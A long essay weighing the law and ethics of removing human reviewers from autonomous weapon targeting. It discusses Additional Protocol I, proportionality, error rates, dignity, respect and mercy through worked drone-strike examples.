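This worry is plausible, because supporters of autonomous weapons often recommend them for use at scale. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), the defence researcher T. X. Hammes notes that Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for delivery in 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots. He expects armies to have thousands of drones in the air at once, and says autonomy is the only practical way to use so many. He also thinks refusing autonomous weapons was right, and will remain right, for missions like the older drone missions, in which analysts and lawyers spent days or weeks on one person. The case of the man in the village yard seems closer to those missions than to a drone swarm fighting an armoured division.

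More attacks can also save lives. Hammes warns that a country without autonomous weapons could suffer many more military and civilian deaths in a major war, and might lose it. He gives no estimate, but a fair count would have to include people saved by a quicker victory. Commanders are responsible for the extra attacks, and could refuse to use the machine where combatants are rare or limit how many targets it may attack in a day. Unless an army commits to limits like these, whoever decides to remove the reviewer should count the extra attacks this makes possible.

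### Easier wars and unjust ones

Safer and cheaper weapons may also lead to more wars. McMahan (2012) observes in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that remotely controlled weapons appeal to democratic leaders who want to fight a war when their citizens don't want to risk their own or their children's lives for it. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over another country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also finds that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention.

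Riesen replies that the same objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer, and that those who raise it need evidence that autonomy is different. Sparrow, who shares the concern, agrees that it isn't specific to autonomous weapons. Riesen's reply is fairly convincing in the case of the village operator. Voters who worry about soldiers being killed have little reason to worry about her, so replacing her with software won't make the war much more popular. Some risk remains, because replacing her may make the war cheaper and removes a limit on how many attacks the army can carry out.

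An accurate weapon can also serve an unjust cause. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) describes a dispute that affects how much this matters. Walzer holds that soldiers who obey the rules of war fight permissibly whatever their side's aims. Revisionists, led by McMahan, reject this, and many of them think it is wrong to kill soldiers who are defending their country against an unjust invasion. If they are right, an invader's machine that correctly identifies 95 of 100 defenders leads to 95 wrongful killings, all of which would be successes in a test of its accuracy. Strawser's principle applies only to just actions, so it gives the invader no reason to use the machine. Civilians in the invaded country still have reason to want as few mistakes as possible, so even the invader should not choose a rule that kills more of them.

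Human reviewers might do some good in an unjust war by refusing to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most revisionists think individuals should follow their conscience when it conflicts with the law, and Simpson and Müller worry that robots would weaken this restraint. Some evidence suggests that people are reluctant to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the chance, but historians have since questioned that figure. Reluctance on that scale would hinder a just army as much as an unjust one. It would also matter less today, because an army that needs only 20 people to choose its targets can easily replace one who refuses.

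## Does the law of armed conflict require a human decision or the most accurate one?

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, is the main treaty on how armies may attack. It mentions neither human reviewers nor autonomous weapons. When diplomats drafted it, they could mostly assume that a person would choose each target. Lawyers now disagree about what its rules imply for a machine that might choose targets better than a person. Some treat the rules as limits on the results of an attack, so a weapon that hits fewer civilians complies better. Others treat them as duties that only people can carry out. The text partly supports both readings. It leaves certain judgments to people, but it doesn't require anyone to approve every shot. It also requires a lot of care in choosing how to attack, without making the lowest error rate a requirement in itself.

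### What attackers have to do

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and prohibits weapons that an army can't direct at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a school usually becomes one only if an army uses it.

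Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about that person's status, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for schools, houses and places of worship. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. In the earlier example, the share of combatants among the people the machine flagged fell from 84% to 32% where combatants were rare. Attacking someone who is probably a civilian violates the presumption. A veto by a reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's would raise the 84% to 98% and the 32% to 84%. Whoever sets the weapon's confidence threshold has to decide whether a one-in-six chance of killing a civilian is acceptable, and has to account for how many combatants are in the area.

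Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances "should" recognise, as hors de combat. An attacker who fails to notice a surrender can therefore still break the rule. It isn't clear whether "should" depends on what a soldier on the spot would have seen or on what the weapon's sensors could show, though if it depended only on the sensors, an army could reduce its duty by fitting worse ones.

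Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

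Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. According to a report in the ICRC's casebook, these reviews are internal and depend on good faith, and states don't have to publish the results.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, and it mainly covers wars between states. But most of its rules on attacks bind non-parties as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required. The ICRC's study of customary law includes distinction, proportionality and precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing from the US Naval War College, agree in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most rules in this part of the Protocol reflect custom. The protection of people hors de combat is also custom, and is older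 than the Protocol. The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The US Defense Department denied that it was custom until 2023, when it added a similar presumption to its manual on the law of war. States also disagree about whether custom requires weapons reviews, although the United States has had a formal review process since 1974.

### The case for judging weapons by their results

Schmitt and Thurnher were responding to a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argue that existing law prohibits some of these weapons and limits how armies may use the rest. A ban could also rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. According to Hollis (2017), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also opposed a ban and preferred to apply existing law.

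Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, lists what is still needed before anyone can apply the law this way. Lawyers would need a standard for comparing machines with people and would have to reassess which precautions are feasible. The weapon would also need constant updates about military advantage, because that affects both what counts as a military objective and how much civilian harm is excessive.

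Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers ever have (Heller 2023). *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2025) gives a legal reason for expecting this. The law sorts people and things into paired categories, such as combatant and civilian, mostly by what an observer can see. An army may attack uniformed soldiers who have no intention of fighting. A soldier who privately wants to surrender isn't protected until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller thinks these rules work because they don't require soldiers to read minds, which people do badly, and that a machine could apply them by classifying what it sees.

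Heller is right about uniforms, but the legal text depends less on appearance than he suggests. An object can be a military objective because of its "purpose", which lawyers usually take to mean its intended future use. A bridge that the enemy plans to cross tomorrow looks the same as one that only farmers will cross. Heller accepts that some decisions about civilians taking part in hostilities need human judgment, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

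Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the state that wants to use it proved that it would comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. The legal scholar Marta Bo objects that there are too few statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how stress, fatigue and stereotypes distort decisions, and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence provides the error rate his test needs, and shooting accuracy doesn't measure how often soldiers mistake civilians for lawful targets.

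The test also compares the machine with the average soldier, but the Protocol doesn't use that standard. If soldiers in some city often hit civilians, a machine that only matched them could still fall short of "everything feasible". Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when they can't trust the machine. But even a trustworthy machine makes mistakes, and a less accurate reviewer can catch many of them if she makes different ones.

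### Does "feasible" mean the most accurate method?

The results reading supports removing the reviewer only when combined with the duty to take all feasible precautions. If the machine alone harms the fewest civilians, that duty seems to require the army to use it alone.

The wording of Article 57 complicates this step, because the duty to choose weapons carefully concerns *incidental* civilian harm, such as the death of someone standing near a target. If the village drone mistakes a man for a fighter, he is the target, so the duty that fits his case most closely is the duty to verify that the target is lawful. Review by an operator who watches the video and can say no is a form of verification. It would be strange to cite this duty as a reason to remove her, unless tests showed that her check caught no errors or led to civilian deaths.

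An army can also benefit from the machine's accuracy without letting it fire alone. The army can show the operator the software's assessment and forbid her to attack anyone the software marks as a civilian. She could still refuse to attack, but she could not overrule a civilian marking. If the software is available and more accurate than she is, Article 57 gives a strong reason to use it this way. Even someone who thinks the law requires a human decision should find it hard to defend letting her attack a man whom the more accurate software has marked as a civilian, because the disagreement is itself a reason for doubt. To justify the attack, she would need better information than her own view of the same footage.

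What counts as feasible depends on the situation. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the word meant "practicable or practically possible", taking account of humanitarian and military considerations at the time. Other states made similar declarations. Review isn't feasible when a missile is seconds away, and it may also be impossible when the enemy is jamming the radio link. Schmitt and Thurnher expected jamming and the speed of combat to push armies towards autonomy. Even without review, an army could hold its fire, and the rule on doubt may require that if nobody can verify the target.

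"Military considerations" are harder to apply, because they let the army count the enemy fighters who would escape. The independent veto in the earlier example saved about 17 civilians and spared 14 combatants. One commander could reasonably call that a feasible precaution, while another might argue that an army can't let 14 fighters go during a battle. The Protocol sets no ratio for weighing civilians saved against combatants spared. It would be much harder to call the veto infeasible when the target is a parked truck and the only drawback is a ten-minute delay.

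A duty to use a safer weapon that the army has is also different from a duty to acquire one. Article 57 applies to people planning an attack, who can choose only from what is available to them. Article 36 mentions acquisition, but it requires the state only to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, not to buy the safest one on the market. An army that owns no precision-guided bombs doesn't break Article 57 simply by using ordinary ones, though it may have to cancel attacks that would be lawful only with better weapons. Similarly, a country that refuses on principle to build autonomous weapons breaks no rule in these articles.

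If an army already has the machine, its commander needs a reason not to use it. He might be saving it for a more important target, or he might have no evidence that it works in this terrain. Software trained on dusty ground did badly in green jungle, so a test somewhere else may not show that the machine is the safer choice here. A government rule that a person must approve every attack is a weaker reason, because the duty to take feasible precautions would mean very little if an army could make a precaution infeasible by forbidding it.

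### The case for human judgment

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people have to apply the law on behalf of states and armed groups, because these are abstract entities. Article 57 refers to people who plan or decide on an attack. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. In 2019 a group of government experts also stated that human judgment is essential for using these weapons lawfully. Neither side's argument depends on the Martens clause, a separate rule that invokes humanity and the public conscience where no treaty applies.

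Bo agrees that complying with the law takes more than recognising and classifying objects. Heller complains that his critics never explain why compliance always requires human judgment, and the wording of Article 57 doesn't explain it either. The article places duties on people, but they can use tools to carry them out. A commander who relies on radar to identify an aircraft is still legally responsible. The ICRC accepts the use of tools for technical tasks, so much of the dispute is about how far in advance a person can make the legal judgment.

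According to the ICRC, the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make before switching it on, because by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. The assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active, and any changes the commander could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the targets, the place and the time. A captain defending a warship in empty sea can probably meet these conditions. Under the ICRC's reading, once the captain has set the limits, nobody has to approve each interception.

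A commander in the village can't do the same. The weapon should attack only targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, but a fighter can surrender or collapse from wounds at any moment. The ICRC therefore considers it "difficult if not impossible" to use autonomous weapons against people lawfully. On this view, the drone would be unlawful in the village even if it made fewer mistakes than the operator. The objection doesn't apply if the operator approves each shot, although she still has to verify every target.

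The ICRC says commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Taken literally, that is too demanding, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. The law allows artillery even though an officer can't guarantee where each shell will land. The ICRC presumably wants a reasonable assessment in advance, which could allow a machine that keeps checking after activation and holds its fire when it detects raised hands. The ICRC would answer that no target profile can cover all the ways people behave in war. Tests could show how often the machine fails to recognise a surrender, but not whether they included the gestures it will encounter in use.

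The ICRC has a related objection to opaque machine learning. It considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user can't understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using one to firing blind. Artillery fire is also partly unpredictable, but crews know that most misses will land near the point they aimed at, whereas an image classifier may misidentify a target on the far side of a village. Reliable results in thousands of tests help answer the objection only if the tests resemble the place where the army will use the weapon. The objection is strongest against software that keeps learning after activation, since the weapon may no longer behave as it did in testing.

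The duty to stop an unlawful attack can't require every weapon to have a person who can intervene until the last moment, because nobody can recall a bullet. It does apply to anyone who is watching and able to stop the attack, so the village operator would break the law if she saw that the man was a policeman and let the drone continue. An army might want to remove her so that nobody could notice such a mistake, but that would be hard to reconcile with the opening words of Article 57, which require "constant care" to spare civilians.

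### Three people a drone might misjudge

Article 41 protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, for example by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. Heller thinks identifying surrender is a task for object recognition, and he may well be right about raised hands or a white flag. The software would have to follow the man for several seconds, because a single frame of raised arms could also show someone about to throw a grenade. It would need to recognise less familiar signals too, such as a shirt waved from a ditch. Article 41 also protects a fighter who is unconscious or too badly wounded to defend himself, even if he makes no signal.

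The operator sees the same video as the drone, so any advantage she has must come from knowing how people behave. She may realise that a man crawling away from a burning truck is hurt, even if she has never seen that movement before. She and the drone also have less reason to shoot than a soldier would. Faking a surrender to kill or capture an enemy is illegal, but it happens, and a soldier who walks up to accept a surrender could die. If a drone waits instead of shooting, only the drone is at risk. It can't escort prisoners, but Article 41 requires captors to release prisoners they can't evacuate because of unusual conditions.

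Owning a rifle doesn't make a farmer a combatant. Fighters who can't distinguish themselves from civilians must carry their weapons openly during an engagement, so a visible rifle is evidence, but weak evidence where many farmers are armed. Suppose a village has 100 fighters and 900 civilians, and all the fighters and one civilian in five carry rifles. Software that recognised rifles perfectly would flag 280 people, 180 of them civilians. Better rifle detection can't fix this; the software would have to identify who belongs to an armed group or is taking part in an attack.

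The operator may know that this family guards its sheep at night, or that fighters passed through an hour ago. If that information is in the army's files, software could use it too. If neither has any information beyond the video, the law presumes that the man is a civilian in case of doubt. A machine could apply that rule by never attacking someone merely for carrying a rifle. It would miss some fighters, but it wouldn't have to determine whether the man is a farmer or a fighter, only detect when it lacks the information to tell. Some military software, however, has been badly overconfident.

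A civilian who sometimes carries ammunition loses his protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts driving ammunition to a gun that is firing at the front as direct participation, but not driving it from a factory to a port. To tell these apart, a classifier would need to know what is in the boxes, where they are going and whether anyone there is fighting. It would also have to stop classifying him as a target when he goes home, because a database that still lists him as a "militant" for what he did earlier could lead to an unlawful attack.

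The ammunition is a military objective, so the army may be allowed to attack the truck even if the driver is protected from attack. His status still matters because, if he is protected, his death counts as civilian harm when the army judges whether the attack is proportionate. An operator with a recent intercepted phone call could know where he is going, but without one she can only guess what is in the boxes. Analysts in Kabul watched Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours and still guessed wrong about his water containers. In the truck driver's case, better intelligence would help more than either a person or a better image classifier.

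### Why proportionality has no accuracy score

A tester can measure some of what goes into a proportionality judgment, such as how accurately software counts the people near a target or predicts the damage from a bomb. But the tester has no record to check for whether three deaths would have been excessive for the military advantage the commander expected. Two careful commanders could disagree about the same attack, and although investigators might later learn that a man killed in it was a farmer, facts of that kind would not show which commander had weighed the deaths correctly.

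The results of an attack don't determine whether it was lawful, because the proportionality rule concerns what the attacker expected. A commander who expected 30 civilian deaths for a trivial gain may have broken the law even if nobody died, and an attack that killed ten civilians may have been lawful if nobody could have known they were there. Software trained to predict how many people die would not learn from such cases which attacks were lawful.

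The military advantage of an attack can also change while the target looks the same. Suppose an enemy radar threatens a helicopter that is due to rescue 40 wounded people at noon. A commander decides that destroying the radar justifies an expected two civilian deaths. By half past twelve, the helicopter has left. The software still identifies the radar perfectly and still expects two deaths, but destroying the radar may now achieve very little. This is why Sassòli wants constant updates. The commander could also write limits into the order, allowing the attack only before noon and only if the software expects no more than two civilian deaths. A machine might obey those limits more reliably than a tired operator, but a person would have decided how many expected civilian deaths the rescue justified.

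The judgment also depends on how lawyers define an attack, and they disagree about whether a weapon that strikes 20 times makes one attack or 20. Suppose 19 strikes each kill one fighter and no civilians, and the remaining strike kills one fighter and 15 civilians in a crowded market, as the commander expected. Counted as one attack, the operation kills 20 fighters and 15 civilians, which some commanders might accept. The market strike alone kills 15 civilians for one fighter and would be much harder to defend. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, so on its view an army couldn't use the other 19 strikes to justify the one in the market. An accuracy score for the whole operation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weapon correctly identified a fighter all 20 times.

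## What is lost when no moral agent decides to kill?

Suppose the village drone has correctly identified the man in the yard as an enemy fighter. He hasn't surrendered, and nobody else is near him. The law allows the army to kill him, and he will die whether the operator or the software fires. Many people still feel that a machine shouldn't kill him. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

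Leveringhaus (2022) replies in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that disgust is a poor guide to ethics, because people can be disgusted by harmless things and unmoved by terrible ones. Tradition doesn't settle the matter either. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* traces the idea that only a morally responsible agent may kill in war to the Lieber Code, the rules Abraham Lincoln commissioned for his army in 1863. But hardly anything except a person could choose whom to shoot then, so the code's drafters had no need to consider any other case.

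Some philosophers think the machine fails to respect the person it kills. Others object that it has no reason of its own to kill him, or that it can't decide to spare him.

### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked states in 2013 to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots. He came to argue that such weapons offend human dignity because they treat people as data. The software compares a person's shape and movements with a profile. Nobody considers whether that particular person has to die, and the person can't plead with anyone for their life.

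In 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill to a criminal trial. A defendant is entitled to have people weigh the evidence against him, and Asaro thinks a person must also deliberate before a weapon kills someone. On this view, a court couldn't leave verdicts to a computer even if the computer convicted fewer innocent people. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Asaro and Sparrow agree that an attacker must recognise the target's humanity, and that a machine can't do this because it doesn't appreciate what a human life is worth.

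The comparison with a trial is strained, because soldiers don't get a hearing from human enemies either. An army is allowed to bomb a barracks full of sleeping cooks without considering what any of them has done. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, worries that military AI dehumanises civilians by reducing them to data points, but a human operator who sees a grey shape with a box around it and a confidence score of 93% is looking at data too. If the wrong lies in treating a man as data, keeping the operator helps only when she can see enough of him to treat him as more than data.

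The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity is the right concept here. In a 2016 essay he argues that people stretch it too far and should keep it for grave violations of an individual's basic rights. A soldier under air attack is in much the same position whether or not the bomber has a crew. Leveringhaus notes that both sides in the debate about assisted suicide appeal to dignity, so it rarely settles a hard question. He also points out that combatants have no moral claim against enemy attack, which makes it difficult to say what right a drone violates when it kills a combatant.

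A defender of the dignity argument can reply to Birnbacher that an act may wrong someone without changing what he experiences. Sparrow gives the example of mutilating a dead soldier, which is a war crime even though the soldier feels nothing. His account of respect also avoids much of the vagueness that Birnbacher objects to.

### Respect between enemies

Sparrow starts from Nagel's principle that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". An attacker can kill someone and still meet this requirement, as long as he considers what makes that person open to attack and accepts that the person might have had a right to be left alone. Sparrow thinks nobody has done this when the drone selects the man in the yard.

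But perhaps the commander has. Sparrow compares him with an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and almost certainly doesn't know who is there. When a soldier buries a landmine, it isn't even settled who the victim will be. If these soldiers can stand in the right relation to the people they kill, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) go further and call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

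Leveringhaus reaches a similar conclusion by separating two choices. A person decides to use the weapon against enemy combatants, and the weapon then selects which combatant to attack. Only the second choice looks troubling, and he compares it to mortar fire on an enemy position. The shell may kill anyone there or no one, and often nobody will ever know why it killed one soldier and not the one beside him. Soldiers die this way because they are soldiers and were in the wrong place. Leveringhaus thinks that if it is no insult to a soldier to be killed by a mortar in this way, it is no insult to be killed by the drone.

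Sparrow has two answers. The first is that the comparison may count against the older weapons. People are also uneasy about landmines, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though chiefly because the mines go on killing civilians after a war. The second is that supporters of autonomous weapons praise their capacity to make complex decisions by themselves, then describe them as mere tools of the commander's will. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less plausible it is that the commander's intention extends to the person it kills.

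Sparrow told an interviewer for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that it is hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and easier to see something wrong with an AI system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. His *Robots and Respect Revisited* also extends the discussion from autonomous weapons to whole military operations. If software planned the operation as well as picking the targets, there might be no commander whose intention the weapon could carry out.

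Oddly, this answer implies that a soldier who buries a landmine may show his victim enough respect, because a mine that kills whoever steps on it counts as a tool. A drone that checks for a uniform, a rifle and raised hands fails the test because it starts to look like an agent of its own, even though Nagel's principle requires an attacker to consider those same facts about a person. Sparrow could insist that a human must consider them, but then the mine also fails, as does much ordinary artillery.

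If the weapon is only a tool, Sparrow appeals to convention. He thinks most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that an act can be disrespectful because people widely understand it that way. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a Hellfire missile does the same damage to a person's body whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon uses the whole system to kill, not just the missile, and that other people can judge what that choice expresses.

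Conventions matter morally. Spitting at someone is an insult only because people take it as one, but that is reason enough not to do it. However, people can change a convention, and they have a strong reason to do so if it leads to deaths. Sparrow accepts that ideas about what shows disrespect vary over time, while the duty to respect even a dead enemy is much more stable. An army could therefore say that it honours the duty by killing as few of the enemy's civilians as it can.

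### Killing for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves reject the argument from respect, but they have another objection to autonomous weapons. With Strawser, whose principle of unnecessary risk favours drones over crewed aircraft, they published *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* in 2015. In outline, they argue:

1. A killing in war is morally deficient unless the killer acts for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant who threatens others.
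2. A machine can't act for moral reasons.
3. So a killing by a machine is deficient in at least one respect, even if a good soldier would have killed the same person.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that engineers can't reproduce moral judgment because no list of rules captures it. A machine that learned from examples might avoid that problem, but it still wouldn't act for moral reasons. The three philosophers imagine an army sending a sociopath into battle. He sees the harm he does as no reason to hold back, though he doesn't enjoy it and may follow every rule. Most people would be uncomfortable about sending him, and a drone doesn't care about the harm it does either.

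Again, the commander might supply the reason that the machine lacks. Suppose he activates the drone because fighters in the valley are about to attack a clinic, and it kills one of them. He had a good reason to kill every fighter there, including this man. An officer who orders mortar fire to protect the clinic acts for the same reason, and nobody thinks the shell needs a reason too. If the drone kills a farmer instead, the commander's reason never applied to him, but the same is true when a human operator mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

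The commander's reason for killing someone has to match the drone's basis for selecting him, though. Software might learn to associate fighters with white pickup trucks and kill a man because he is standing beside one. If he happens to be a fighter, a test would count the strike as a success. But the software selected him because of the truck, and it was only luck that he was also a fighter, which was the commander's reason for killing him. A commander can rely on his own reasons only if he knows roughly what the software responds to, and with some machine-learning systems he won't.

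Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the sociopath had a commander too, and that the commander's good intentions don't make anyone comfortable about sending a sociopath. This is their strongest point, but the discomfort may have other sources. People expect a sociopath to do terrible things once nobody is watching. They also think he *ought* to care, which nobody thinks about a drone. To remove the worry about his conduct, suppose years of reliable records show he mistakes 2 civilians in 100 for fighters, while a kind and conscientious soldier mistakes 5. A civilian who believed the records would want the army to send the sociopath.

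Leveringhaus describes two traditions behind the disagreement. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, judges a killing by the killer's intentions. The other asks whether the person killed had made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. Suppose a bystander shoots a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, but does so only because he dislikes the gunman's accent. People will think badly of the bystander, but the gunman can hardly complain that he was wronged. In this case, at least, the killer's reasons seem to matter more to how people should judge him than to whether the killing was permissible.

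Human soldiers often don't meet the standard either. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and bombed the coordinates they were given without seeing their targets. Leveringhaus doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Some soldiers fire because they are afraid, or because a friend died that morning. Keeping a reviewer ensures only that the person approving the shot is capable of acting for the right reasons.

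Some critics simply insist that a person must make these judgments. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, the columnist Charles Camosy discusses a military programme to score how likely a target is to be a civilian and how many civilian deaths an attack would be worth. He grants that it will lead to fewer mistakes, but holds that just-war judgments "absolutely require a human being". But human beings already make that kind of judgment when they decide in advance what those scores should allow. To show that this isn't enough, Camosy would need to explain why someone must judge each attack again at the time. One possible reason is that a person judging at the time has the power to spare an enemy.

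### The power not to shoot

During the First World War, the British officer and poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier bathing behind enemy lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the soldier. Walzer discusses this in *Just and Unjust Wars* along with several similar stories. In one, George Orwell, fighting in Spain, doesn't fire at a man running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Both enemy soldiers were lawful targets. Neither had surrendered, and either might have been shooting back an hour later.

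Leveringhaus builds an argument on this kind of restraint. He says human agency includes the power to refuse an order to kill, which soldiers have often used. Once an autonomous weapon has selected its target, it will attack, and no one can take pity on the man and reconsider. Leveringhaus argues that killing someone is rarely a good thing, even when it is permissible, and that pity is sometimes a good reason not to do it, though he doesn't claim that an enemy soldier has a right to mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes the same point about compassion.

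People can also use their freedom to do much worse than they were ordered to. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage, and the United States later charged him with murdering 17 civilians. A machine that feels no pity also feels no hatred, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. It is probably impossible to know whether soldiers' mercy has saved more lives than their cruelty has taken, because soldiers rarely report the people they chose not to shoot and have obvious reasons to hide a massacre.

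But an army doesn't have to accept both. If the village operator has only a veto, she can be merciful but can't use the drone as Bales used his rifle. She might still be merciful unfairly. If she hates one ethnic group, she may approve every shot at its members and carefully check the shots at everyone else. That would be a serious injustice, since mistaken shots would fall more heavily on that group. But even its members would be no more likely to be hit than if the drone fired alone. A veto is therefore a good answer to the objection about cruelty, while the final-say rule is not.

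Engineers could instead build some restraint into a drone, such as a rule against attacking anyone who is undressed. Graves's bather was killed when his life depended on a sergeant's sympathy, and this rule would have saved him. But engineers can write rules only for situations they think of, and they might not have thought of a man holding up his trousers. It also isn't clear that a rule can replace mercy. A drone that spared one fighter in 20 at random might save more lives than pity does, and the fighters it spared might not care that nobody would call it merciful.

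Leveringhaus admits that modern weapons had already removed much of the chance to reconsider. But a bomber pilot still has to press the button, and Leveringhaus thinks removing that last chance is a further loss. He is less sure about a person on the loop who has only a tiny chance of stopping the weapon. The value of the operator's power to refuse depends on how often she would spare someone she may lawfully kill. In the earlier worked examples, the reviewer refused to attack 15% of the fighters the machine had flagged, but only because the reviewer misidentified them. There seems to be no figure for how often drone operators recognise a fighter and let him live.

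### Whose claim comes first?

The Russian drone whose wreckage contained an Nvidia module killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy as they ran for shelter in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. By Moffett's account, the drone's software was searching for fuel canisters, and the drone went off course and exploded near the three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon against civilians. Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas cylinders as the type of target and had chosen which petrol station to send it towards.

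Most of what Heyns and Sparrow say about intended targets doesn't apply to these deaths. No algorithm selected these three people as targets, so nobody could say that one misjudged or insulted them. A drone that flew more accurately might have saved them. Their case shows that a human decision mainly benefits the people a weapon aims at, who are mostly fighters, while greater accuracy mainly benefits civilians. A civilian whom the software mistakes for a fighter can complain both that he was innocent and that nobody considered his case.

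The village figures help to show how bad a death without a human decision would have to be to justify giving the operator the final say. A civilian there faces a 2% risk of attack from the machine alone and a 5% risk if she has the final say. Let *d* be how bad it is for him to die and *i* the additional badness of dying by a machine's decision, and assume that every attack kills. He should prefer the operator only if

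5*d* < 2(*d* + *i*), or equivalently *i* > 1.5*d*.

The indignity would have to be one and a half times as bad as death, and very few people can believe that about their own death.

A fighter in the village, by contrast, may well prefer a human decision, because the operator and the machine each detect 95% of fighters and his risk is the same either way. Among 100 fighters and 900 civilians, the machine kills 95 fighters and 18 civilians, so 113 people die without a human deciding to kill them. If the operator has the final say, a human decides every killing, but she kills 45 civilians, 27 more than the machine.

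For someone willing to add up the harms, the 27 extra civilian deaths in the village are worth accepting only if about four killings by machine, or fewer, are as bad as one more civilian death. Someone who thinks it takes 100 such killings to equal one civilian death should accept only about one extra death.

Sparrow's comparison of the disrespect to mistreating a corpse suggests that disrespecting four people doesn't outweigh one civilian's life. If an army could save a trapped civilian only by driving a truck over the bodies of four dead enemies, that would be horrible, but few people would leave her to die. The comparison isn't perfect, because the man in the yard is alive and has more at stake than a corpse. But the army will kill him in any case, so he loses only having someone decide on his death.

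Many philosophers would object to weighing dignity against lives in this way. Leveringhaus says that in non-consequentialist ethics, dignity can't be traded against the total number of lives saved. But his own argument about human agency does allow a trade. He thinks armies should give up the power to refuse only if the gain in lives is large, though he doesn't say how large. Saving 27 of 45 civilians would seem to be enough by any reasonable standard.

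The stricter position doesn't support the final-say rule either. If the army may never insult a fighter's dignity for the sake of civilians, it also needs a very good excuse for attacking 45 civilians when it could have attacked 18. Someone who treats both duties as absolute should want the army to hold its fire or attack only when the machine and the operator agree. Under this veto rule, a person decides on each death, and if the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's, fewer civilians die than if either decided alone. For most attacks, people who care about dignity and people who care about accuracy can both support this rule.

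They diverge when a veto leads to more civilian deaths. Take the weaker reviewer from the earlier example, who saves about 17 civilians but spares 14 fighters, and suppose the fighters are gunmen on their way to a massacre. If each gunman she spares goes on to kill two people, her veto leads to about a dozen more civilian deaths than it prevents. Anyone defending it on grounds of dignity would have to think that about nine killings by machine are as bad as one civilian death. The gunmen, unlike the people they would kill, have also brought the danger on themselves.

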